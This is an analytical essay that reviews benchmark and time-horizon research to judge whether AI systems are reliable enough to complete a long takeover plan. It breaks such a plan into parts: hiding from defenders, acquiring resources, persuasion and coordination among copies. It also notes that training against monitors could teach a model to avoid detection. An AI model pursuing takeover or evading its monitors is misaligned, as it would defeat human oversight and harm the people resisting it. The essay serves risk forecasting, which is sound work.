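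Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, found similar sudden drops in stronger models. They took tasks from four settings (web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robots) and lengthened them by adding necessary steps or joining several tasks. GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet mostly kept succeeding at first, then their success rates fell sharply. The drop came after very few additions in web browsing and much later in databases and operating systems. With simulated robots, success rates fell steeply almost from the start. Passing a test at one length therefore doesn't by itself show how close a system is to its limit.

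Length can cause errors even when every step is simple. *Staying on Task* (Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on long lists of sums, codes to sort, words to look up and tables to rearrange. The shortest documents had about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), counting both the input and the required output, and the longest had about 128,000. Average accuracy fell by 62.8% between these lengths. The accuracy of the best model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fell from 91% to 55%.

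That average combines very different results across tasks. At the greatest length, DeepSeek V4 Flash still got 96% of the sums right but only 26% of the table entries. When Willette and colleagues removed the line numbers from the lists, accuracy at sorting and looking up fell by about two thirds. The models often copied the wrong codes but sorted them correctly, so they could still sort after losing their place in the document.

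Their errors also clustered. DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 41 of the 240 longest documents without a mistake, although its average accuracy was 55%. Each document contained hundreds or thousands of items, so if the errors had been spread evenly, it would almost certainly have completed none. As in the earlier example with two kinds of run, estimating the chance of a perfect run from the average error rate gives a figure that is far too low.

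### Why the studies disagree about the shape

The four experiments and METR's data show three patterns: a gradual decline, a geometric decline, and a plateau followed by a sudden drop. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers plotted on the horizontal axis.

Khanal and colleagues describe the decline in success on longer tasks as faster than geometric. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of the shortest tasks. They treat tasks of 30 to 120 minutes as about four times as long, based on a rough count of the agent's steps, which predicts a success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33%. The actual rate was 22.2%. But in human time, those tasks are at least six times as long as the shortest ones, and often far longer. Measured that way, the decline is much slower than geometric. The models averaged 76.3% on five-minute tasks, which would imply about 0.15% on two-hour tasks if the chance of failure per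 minute were constant. They averaged 52.1% on tasks of two hours or more. The conclusion therefore depends on whether length is measured in agent steps or human time.

Averaging over different tasks also changes the shape of the curve of success against task length. METR's tasks differ in many ways besides length, and some of the long ones are easy for AI systems, which keeps the average up as length increases. Mittal and *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* make tasks longer while keeping them the same kind, so easy long tasks are less likely to hide a limit. A takeover plan would be one particular sequence of tasks, and if a system reached a limit partway through, its good average on other long tasks would not help it.

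The researchers also disagree about what causes the decline. Mittal shortened the record of earlier steps that the models could see, and success fell faster. He concludes that the number of steps matters more than the amount of text. But shortening the record also removed the models' own earlier work, which they may have needed. In Zhao's experiment, most of the drop came from a longer prompt. In *Staying on Task*, the amount of text and the number of operations grew together. Nobody has yet separated the two causes in realistic work.

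Some failures on long tasks occur too early to result from a build-up of errors. GLM-4.5 Air failed before finishing the first part of the task in 1% of runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to errors that lead to further errors. A simpler explanation is that the first part of a long task is often harder than an entire short one, or that reading long instructions impairs the model's performance from the start.

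Other studies provide better evidence that errors persist. The models Sinha and colleagues tested made more mistakes when they could see more of their own earlier mistakes, unless they reasoned before answering. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to examine 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The first fault typically occurred 18% of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, the agents' record contained evidence of the error before the final failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. For example, an agent might receive a search result that contradicts its assumption and carry on regardless.

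These percentages can't be used as repair rates when estimating whether a long plan would succeed, because the researchers looked only at runs that failed. Runs in which an agent noticed and fixed its error would mostly have succeeded, so the sample would have excluded them. The percentages do show that an agent can have evidence of its error and still fail to fix it. A system carrying out a takeover plan might similarly have signs that someone had discovered it and fail to change course.

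The effect of reasoning makes it harder to apply these experiments to current systems. Willette and colleagues turned reasoning off, and Khanal and colleagues did so for two of their models. Most of Mittal's models date from before reasoning models were common. All the models tested are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the success rates are out of date. The finding that models with similar scores on short tasks can decline very differently on longer ones is less likely to be out of date, but researchers would need to repeat the experiments on current systems to be sure.

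### Criticisms of time horizons

In the most sweeping criticism, *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that we can learn almost nothing of substance about AI progress from METR's data. He estimates that METR timed only about three successful human attempts per task on its main set, mostly by people its staff knew professionally. METR paid them by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly, but it also offered bonuses for speed. When METR tested issues from its own code, the code's maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than outside contractors. An AI agent would have a much shorter time horizon if measured against those maintainers instead of the contractors.

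If every task's length were overestimated by the same factor, every horizon would be too high by that factor, but the shape of the curve would not change. Witkin replies that the overestimate may be larger for long tasks, because expertise saves more time on them. The long tasks would then be closer in length to the short ones, and success would fall faster with length than METR's curve shows.

Another post, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, points to a bias in the other direction. METR measures task lengths using only the times of people who succeeded, and those who failed would presumably have needed longer. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by one of the main researchers behind the method, agrees that counting failed attempts as evidence of greater length would raise the measured lengths, but adds that many people failed for irrelevant reasons.

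Witkin suspects that some models had seen the answers in training, because solutions to about a third of the task groups he could check were public. METR later recalculated the horizons using only private tasks. Most 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, some up and some down, so memorised answers probably did not have a large effect on most of them. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because it had done so well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks. Even if that is right, those few tasks accounted for most of the drop of almost five hours.

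The data are weakest for the longest tasks, which are the most relevant to a takeover plan. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, an update from January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. By its analysis, about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed as 16 hours could take a person four.

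The 80% horizons are less certain than the 50% ones. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis on an online forum, gives each task its own difficulty instead of assuming that tasks of equal length are equally hard. For a randomly chosen task, it puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's 15. METR researchers replied that their curve already includes the hard tasks at each length, and the post's author accepted part of this. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as high as METR's for recent systems. He suggested that the reanalysis treated errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty.

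Careful analysts of nearly the same data can disagree by a factor of ten or more about the task length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time. Many steps of a long plan would need far higher reliability than 80%. METR says that measuring the task length at which a system succeeds 99% of the time would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. METR's data contain no such set of tasks.

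The general decline in success with task length and the comparison between systems are the most robust results. Both the original and the enlarged task sets give a doubling time of about 196 days for the 50% horizon since 2019, although the earliest models' scores come from the original set in both cases. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days on the original set to 131 on the enlarged one. Estimates for individual models changed more. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, but GPT-5 remained far ahead.

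Success rates may not even fall with task length on every set of software tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should be a reasonable proxy for the hours a job takes, and METR's researcher has no explanation for the result.

METR's tasks also seldom penalize a single mistake, so an agent's success rate could be much lower than its time horizon suggests on work where it can't undo its errors. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A plan that takes a working year of human labour would be more than 100 times as long.

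## Do systems that score higher in one field make fewer errors in others?

A takeover plan would differ from most tests in subject as well as length. Researchers have mostly tested coding, science and factual knowledge, whereas a plan would also require persuasion, secrecy and judgement about people. If the systems that do best at coding also do best at everything else, coding scores are some evidence of those other abilities.

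On the tests that researchers have compared, systems that score higher in one field usually score higher in others. But these comparisons don't show how many errors a system will make in a field where nobody has tested it. Some kinds of error also have little to do with general ability.

### How factor analysis works

Suppose five AI systems take three exams and get these invented scores, in percent:

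| System | Coding | Law | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| D | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| E | 70 | 70 | 50 |

Systems that do well on one exam tend to do well on the others. The correlation between scores is 0.8 for coding and law, 0.8 for coding and maths, and 0.7 for law and maths. A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and 1 means the scores rise together in a perfect straight line.

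To summarise the table, a statistician first puts the exams on a common scale by subtracting each exam's average and dividing by its spread. They then find the weighted sum of the three results that captures as much of the variation between systems as possible. The best weights here are almost equal, so the sum is close to a plain average, with D first, E just behind and A last. This sum accounts for 84% of the variation. The rest consists of differences such as B being better than A at law but worse at maths.

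Statisticians call this weighted sum the first principal component. Factor analysis is a similar method that counts only the variation the tests share. Researchers use both methods, and the resulting percentages aren't strictly comparable. When one dimension accounts for much of the variation, researchers call it a general factor. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed the idea in 1904 to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In people, the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation, as Krakauer notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

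### The general factor in AI systems

The correlation between tests is usually higher for language models. Ilić and Gignac published an early large study in 2024, covering 591 models and 12 tests, and found an average correlation of 0.73. They thought the general factor reflected acquired knowledge more than an ability to solve new kinds of problem. If they were right, the general factor is a weaker guide to performance on a takeover plan, which would involve many new problems.

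*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten tests. The scores came from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores, and all ten tests correlated strongly with it.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used the same firm's results from July 2026, which included 96 configurations with scores on all twelve tests. A configuration is a model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. The correlation between tests averaged 0.79 and was positive for every pair. Four of the tests imitate paid or practical work, such as customer support for a bank. These four correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with one another.

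Zhu then hid each of the four work tests in turn and predicted the models' scores on it from their scores on the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the differences between models on the hidden test. This is good evidence that a model's results in several fields predict how well it will do in another field compared with other models.

The prediction had two advantages that a forecast about a takeover plan would lack. The eleven tests included the other three work tests, so some of them were always similar to the hidden test. The method also needed some models' results on the hidden test to learn how the other scores relate to it, and nobody has such results for a takeover plan.

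### How much of the factor is progress over time?

Models released later tend to be better at everything, and this alone can produce high correlations between scores on different tests. Suppose that every model from 2023 scores between 20% and 30% on two tests, and every model from 2026 scores between 80% and 90% on both. Even if the two scores are unrelated among models from the same year, the correlation across all the models is about 0.99.

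Release date accounts for about half of the variation in Zhu's general factor. When Zhu removed the time trend from every test, the factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of that fall is very uncertain, and the data are compatible with anything from no fall to a 33-point fall. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that model size has a similar effect in an older collection of open models. Zhu reports that removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation in that collection from 0.64 to 0.48.

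Newer and larger models are better, so next year's models will probably make fewer errors than this year's in most tested fields. A high correlation between fields is less useful for choosing between two models released in the same month, because much of it comes from comparing old models with new ones.

Krakauer looked for this by grouping models by release date. On four tests, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among those released after September 2024, when developers began to specialise in reasoning. The drop is large, but the groups had only eight and four models, too few to rule out chance.

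*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,272 models on 56 subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that ranges from law to abstract algebra. The correlations between subjects ran from 0.49 to 0.99, with a median of 0.92. But about 98% of the models were variants that members of the public had made from a fairly small set of base models, so the collection contains far fewer than 4,272 independent cases. The subjects also share one question format, which may raise the correlations.

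### Abilities that don't follow the general factor

A single overall score leaves out some real differences. In Zhu's prediction test, summarising the other scores with three factors instead of one average raised the share explained from 77% to 81%. That was with linear methods, which predicted best; with methods based on decision trees, the single average did better. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 4,000 open models and found that a general factor plus a separate factor for each test described them best. It also found that gains from scaling on one test could come with worse performance on another.

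Some pairs of tests barely correlate. Krakauer reports a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the academic knowledge test MMLU. I would not put much weight on that number, which would imply that a model's programming skill does not help predict its academic knowledge.

 Few models had scores on both tests, and many recent ones score near the top of HumanEval, which leaves only small differences to correlate.

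Haznitrama and colleagues found another gap when they adapted three psychological tests for language models and gave them to at most ten models, again a small sample. The models' average results across the three tests correlated strongly with their general scores, at 0.86. But results on one version of one test, in which the model completes a pattern of shapes in an image, correlated with general scores at only 0.09.

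These exceptions matter because the general factor describes only the tests it was calculated from. Developers and testers choose tests on which current models differ, and developers then work to raise their models' scores. None of these collections tests whether a model can hide a plan from investigators or keep a human accomplice loyal. Those abilities might correlate with the general factor as strongly as law and coding do, or as weakly as performance on the picture puzzles does.

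### Why a ranking doesn't give an error rate

As the contract negotiator example showed, a test can rank systems perfectly without revealing how often they fail at another task. Factor analysis has the same limit because it begins by subtracting each test's average, which removes information about how hard the test was.

The research group Epoch AI keeps difficulty in the calculation. Its Epoch Capabilities Index places models and tests on one scale, using this formula:

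score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability, 73% on a test one unit easier, and 95% on a test three units easier.

Nobody knows the difficulty (D) or slope (a) of a new task. Suppose a model scores 95% on a coding test, which puts it three units above the test's difficulty. If deceiving a team of investigators is five units harder than the coding test, the model will succeed about 12% of the time. If the deception is one unit easier than the test, the model will succeed about 98% of the time. The model's position on the index is the same in both cases. To find the task's difficulty, someone would have to test several models on it.

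The units of the index are also partly a matter of convention. Epoch first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and later 150 because it had changed the scale, which is as harmless as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The choice of an S-shaped curve matters more, because the curve determines how much capability each gain in benchmark score represents. With this curve, going from 99% to 99.9% takes as much extra capability as going from 50% to 91%. Another curve could fit the scores about as well and make the step from 99% to 99.9% much larger or smaller.

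Errors compound over the steps of a long plan, so that last gain in accuracy can matter more than all the earlier ones. We therefore can't predict from a steady rise in the index when a system will become accurate enough.

### Do better models fail more predictably?

Newer models make fewer errors on tests, on average. Rabanser and colleagues studied whether the remaining errors have also become easier to tolerate. They gave each model 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants that involves web browsing and handling files, and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, broke some of the tools, changed data formats, and asked the models how confident they were in their work. They calculated twelve measures from the results.

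Overall reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely at all on GAIA. The measures moved very differently:

| Measure | Change in recent models |
|---|---|
| Consistency from one run to the next | little improvement |
| Success after someone rewords the instructions | modest improvement, with large differences between models |
| Match between average confidence and average success | clear improvement |
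| Higher confidence on successes than on failures | better in customer service, no better or worse on GAIA |
| Obeying rules, such as checking a customer's identity | clear improvement |

Models can make fewer errors than before despite the weak result for consistency. A model that always fails a task has a consistency of 1, while a successor that succeeds on 70% of runs scores only 0.16. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, so their runs vary more.

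A model that claims 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them matches its confidence to its success on average, but its confidence doesn't show which tasks it will fail. Recent models have improved more consistently at matching their average success rate than at predicting which tasks they will fail. A system carrying out a takeover plan would need to predict which steps were likely to go wrong so that it could avoid them or check them first.

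The study covers only two sets of tasks, one of them very small, and uses one agent set-up for each. Another AI model judged whether the agents had broken rules.

### Guessing when a model doesn't know

Factual questions give a clearer case of an error that doesn't follow general ability. When a model doesn't know an answer, it can say so or it can guess. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that most tests encourage guessing, because they reward right answers and don't penalise wrong ones. The firm built a test that does penalise them. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, includes what the firm calls a hallucination rate:

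wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer among only the questions it fails to answer correctly, so a model that knows a great deal can still have a high rate.

The next table compares this guessing rate with models' positions on the firm's Intelligence Index, which averages nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The positions come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November. The firm reported the guessing rates for Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon in October.

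| Model | Intelligence Index | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | first | about 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | second, about 62 | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 60 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 59 | 50% |

The figure for Fable 5.2 is calculated from its other results. It answered 79% of questions correctly and had a net score of 67, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It therefore got about 12% wrong, which is about 57% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. Because of rounding, the true rate could be a few points above or below 57%.

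The last three models are within about three points of one another on the index, yet GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more than five times as often as Gemini 4 Carbon when it lacks the answer. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which also ranks below GPT-6.2 Astra, has a guessing rate of 4%. Some very weak models also have low rates. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest, at 8%.

A model with a lower guessing rate can still give more false answers in total. Suppose one model can correctly answer 80% of questions and guesses on 60% of the rest, while another can correctly answer 20% and guesses on 20% of the rest. If every guess is wrong, the first gives wrong answers to 12% of all questions and the second to 16%. Which model is more reliable depends on whether a user can choose questions the model is likely to answer correctly.

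The guessing rate also changes with settings and training. Gemini 4 Carbon guesses 11% of the time at high reasoning effort and 4% at medium effort. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had cut the rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra without losing accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra then gained five points on the general index and guessed 59% of the time. Artificial Analysis had changed the questions in between, so the 51% and 59% rates aren't strictly comparable.

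Google's models changed even more. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from early 2026, gives Gemini 3 Pro a guessing rate of 88%, compared with 58% for Claude Opus 4.5, although Gemini knew more of the answers. Less than a year later, Google's models had the lowest guessing rates among the leading developers. It would therefore have been a mistake to count on Gemini's guessing to spoil a takeover plan, since the flaw mostly disappeared in that time.

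Guessing would do less harm to a takeover plan if the system could check its guesses before they did damage. No one has tested whether models that guess on factual questions would also guess while carrying out such a plan, when they could often look for more information before acting.

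## How much does one system's error rate vary between kinds of work?

A system that ranks near the top on most tests can do one kind of work well and still fail at most tasks in another. Sometimes the cause is a specific weakness, such as trouble using a mouse. Other differences seem to depend on whether anyone can quickly check the result. A takeover plan would mix many kinds of work, so a system's average error rate could be a poor guide to its chances of carrying one out.

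### Time horizons outside software

In 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated time horizons on nine existing benchmarks, using public scores and rough figures for how long the tasks take people instead of new experiments. It put the best models' 50% horizons at roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, contest maths and science questions. The horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on two tests of computer use, in which a model operates websites or desktop programs as an office worker would.

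A gap of that size changes error rates a lot. When METR had only an overall score for a benchmark, it assumed that each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. On that assumption, a system with a 100-minute horizon in software would fail about 12% of ten-minute software tasks. If its horizon in computer use were two minutes, it would fail about 80% of ten-minute computer-use tasks.

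Inaccurate mouse clicks may have caused much of the gap. The paper introducing OSWorld, one of the two tests, attributes 75% of failures to them. METR doubts that they explain the low scores on the other test, WebArena, where models can read a page's underlying structure. A system that clicks inaccurately could also do many of the same jobs by typing commands, so its clicking errors would matter to a takeover plan only for steps that require clicking.

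Horizons in computer use were growing about as fast as those in software, but were about two years behind. If a horizon doubles every four months, it grows 50-fold in just under two years, so a high error rate in one kind of work may only mean that the ability will arrive later. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months. If one horizon doubles every four months and another every 20, the ratio between them grows more than fivefold each year. METR had data on too few fields with short horizons to tell whether such fields usually catch up.

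In some kinds of work, a much longer task is only somewhat harder. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes, and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR suspects that a longer video doesn't add many steps, because the questions stay about the same length. A system that watched security cameras for an hour might similarly make few more errors than one that watched for two minutes.

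The levels are long out of date, and the study probably understates how much error rates vary because it relies on benchmarks. These are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on. METR notes that they mostly leave out the skills required for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Of the two, management is more relevant to a takeover plan.

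### METR's judgment tasks

In November 2026, METR tried to test a wider range of work. Its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that take people far longer than those in the original set, and others that are more open-ended.

Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The time horizon of the best models, meaning the length of task they can finish, now doubles about every 3.6 months (about 110 days), or grows tenfold in a year. That doubling time is shorter than METR's January estimate for models released since 2023, but longer than the 89 days it gave for those released since 2024.

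Models did much worse on tasks that require judgment. In one, they designed new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

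Models had nevertheless improved at designing tests. Newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This seems to conflict with the finding that no design was useful, unless the bar was lower than what METR's staff would want to use. The ratings also have no units, so they can't show how fast models are improving or how much more they need to improve.

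METR (2026) had found a similar difference between kinds of work within a single model. In June, it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. On a more open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. It also occasionally misread subtle instructions in difficult software tasks. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

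Claude Mythos 5.2, the successor to Fable 5.1, improved most visibly on verifiable tasks, whose results someone can check quickly and clearly, often with a program. METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on these tasks, based mainly on a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR was uncertain, but still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

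### The feedback these tasks lacked

In reinforcement learning with automatic checking, a developer can have a model attempt a coding problem thousands of times, run each program, and reinforce whatever led to the ones that passed. Easy checking also helps after training, because the model can test its own program and try again.

Designing a test of AI systems offers much less help at either stage. To find out whether a design is good, researchers may have to build the test, run it on several models, and work out whether the scores measure what they should. The answer comes only after the design is finished, and getting it can take an expert days, so a developer can't easily repeat the process thousands of times.

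Philosophical arguments have no eventual outcome to check a model's answers against. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on a set of conceptual arguments that came with ratings, and the November task was probably similar. A low score on such a task means that the model disagreed with careful readers, who may sometimes be wrong.

Progress over time fits this explanation. Epoch AI found that AI capabilities had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and maths, and cautioned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check. Progress did not accelerate on WeirdML V2, where models work without external tools. Epoch suggests this is because developers' recent training has not focused on that set-up, but it had only about a year of earlier data to compare with.

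Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan go further in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), which describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. METR's results are better evidence that a gap exists than that it is growing. METR has measured how fast time horizons grow on software tasks, but it has only verbal ratings for the judgment tasks, and those ratings rose. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind METR's update, expects that trends on hard-to-check tasks will remain difficult to establish. METR's judgment tasks also differ from its software tasks in subject and required skills, so a lack of feedback may not be the only reason for the low scores.

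### Success rates inside OpenAI

Even METR's open-ended tasks are tests written by researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November post subtitled "The jagged frontier", instead covers work that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. "Jagged" means that one system's ability differs greatly between tasks that seem similarly hard to people.

Agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). Their success varied widely between kinds of work. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks involving inference code, the software that runs a trained model (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

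Missing feedback can't easily explain that difference, because an engineer can usually test inference code by running it and comparing its output and speed with a target. The high error rate on this verifiable work may come from the number of parts that have to work together, or the tasks may be longer.

OpenAI explained how it judged success in a September post with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI agent classified each piece of delegated work as a success or a failure, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated they would take a person. It left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. If OpenAI used the same method in November, the excluded cases could change the success rate substantially. Suppose the outcome was uncertain for 30 of every 100 tasks and agents completed 46% of the other 70. The true success rate could be anywhere from 32%, if all the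 uncertain tasks failed, to 62%, if they all succeeded. Open-ended work is harder to classify, so the method probably leaves out more of it.

Researchers also have little reason to give an agent work that they expect it to get wrong, so the success rate is higher than it would be on a random sample of their work. In September, high-level planning still made up a minimal share of what the agents produced, but researchers were handing over longer and more complex tasks. The rise from 23% to 46% between March and November understates how much the agents improved if the tasks became harder, and overstates it if researchers got better at choosing suitable tasks and explaining them.

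In the six months before September's post, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The unaided success rate is more relevant to a takeover plan, because the researchers who correct an agent's work at OpenAI would presumably not help it take control. Other copies of the system might help, but they could miss the same errors.

### Do benchmarks exaggerate time horizons?

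In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses OpenAI's figures, and similar ones from Google, to criticize forecasts based on benchmarks. He compares the length of tasks each company's models can complete in internal work with the length that benchmarks suggest. Google's figures come from its description of Gemini 4 Argon.

For the benchmark horizons in this comparison, Naam relies on estimates that convert a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a METR time horizon, not on measurements by METR. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. The original AI 2027 scenario gives horizons more than 110 times as long as either company's.

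Naam estimates that the best models available on September 1 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. That puts the internal horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply, and argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks over the messier tasks of real work.

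Naam lists three objections to the comparison: the Epoch index may not be the ideal measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some of the internal tasks may be impossible.

The objection about the index has some merit, since 26.7 hours is beyond what METR's earlier tasks could reliably measure. METR's own horizons are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that a systematic error in human completion times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, though the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Dividing the benchmark horizons by 2.3 would still leave them about 14 times as long as OpenAI's internal one.

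Anthropic's position matters for forecasts about the most advanced company, but it can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because those compare benchmark and internal horizons for the same models. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures.

Impossible tasks could explain much more. A researcher might ask an agent to make a wrong idea work, or to fix a system that the agent has no permission to change. Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two hours on tasks that can be done. If 15% of the tasks it receives are impossible, it has to complete 94% of the others to succeed 80% of the time overall. With the slope METR assumed in its 2025 study, its 80% horizon falls to about 24 minutes, while its 50% horizon falls only to about six and a half hours. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, the system could not reach an 80%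 success rate at any task length.

When METR enlarged its benchmark in January, it removed or revised many tasks, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could get a high score by cheating. Such changes make a benchmark fairer but less like ordinary work, where such problems are more common.

The gap seems smaller at a 50% success rate. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, so their 50% horizon was probably two or three hours. If the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra on the benchmark is also a 50% horizon, it is perhaps 10 to 20 times longer. The comparison is loose because OpenAI's researchers may have used several models.

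Another possible reason for the gap is that the human times refer to different people. If OpenAI estimates how long its own experienced researchers would need, while METR times people who are new to each task, the same work will look much shorter in OpenAI's data. The maintainers of METR's code were at least five times faster than outside contractors. If this effect and the impossible tasks each made a fivefold difference, together they would account for a factor of 25.

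Naam's comparison is therefore good evidence that a benchmark horizon doesn't carry over directly to work inside a company, but weaker evidence that the models are 33 times less capable than benchmarks suggest. Some of the differences would also matter in a takeover plan. The plan might include impossible steps, and a system that failed to recognise them could waste time or expose itself. But a system that recognised such a step could drop it and try something else, which an agent with a fixed assignment usually can't do.

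### Which parts of a takeover plan have clear feedback?

Nearly every ability needed for a takeover plan involves some results the system could check immediately and others it might discover too late.

| Part of the plan | What the system could check quickly | What it might learn too late |
|---|---|---|
| Technical operations | whether a program runs or a password works | whether a defender has noticed |
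| Acquiring resources | how much money or computing power it has | whether a payment has made a bank suspicious |
| Persuasion | whether a person replies and agrees | whether that person keeps the promise or tells someone |
| Planning against opponents | how simulated opponents react | how real governments and rival AI systems react |
| Coordination | whether other copies received a message | whether another system will pursue its own goals instead |

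Error rates on coding tests are most relevant to the middle column. The right-hand column is more like METR's judgment tasks, because feedback is slow or absent in both, but the subjects are very different. A model that can't design a useful test of AI systems might still be good at guessing what a bank will find suspicious, and no one has measured how closely those abilities are related.

Developers could reduce these errors without meaning to. If they penalise a model in training whenever a monitor catches it breaking a rule, the model gets feedback on which kinds of rule-breaking the monitor catches. It might learn to obey the rules or to avoid being caught. This feedback would make concealment a more verifiable task, at least against monitors of that kind.

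People also get little feedback on whom to trust or when to act, and they make many mistakes about both. But they did better than models on METR's judgment tasks, and at least some of the people resisting a takeover would be experts at making these judgments.

An average error rate across different kinds of work can make a plan look more or less likely to succeed than it is. Suppose a plan consists of ten tasks that must all succeed on the first attempt. The system succeeds at 79% of the easier kind of task and 25% of the harder kind, like OpenAI's agents with training runs and inference code. If the plan has five tasks of each kind, the average success rate is 52%, which suggests a 0.14% chance of completing the plan. That is about five times the real chance, which is 0.79⁵ × 0.25⁵, or 0.03%. If the system finds a plan with ten tasks of only the easier kind, its chance is 9.5%, about 65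 times the estimate based on the average.

A system could avoid its weak points more easily in some types of takeover than in others. A sudden attempt would have to stay hidden until it was too late to stop, and concealment is one of the parts of a takeover plan with the least feedback. A gradual takeover by mostly legal means would need less concealment.

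## How reliable are systems in long cyber and self-replication tests?

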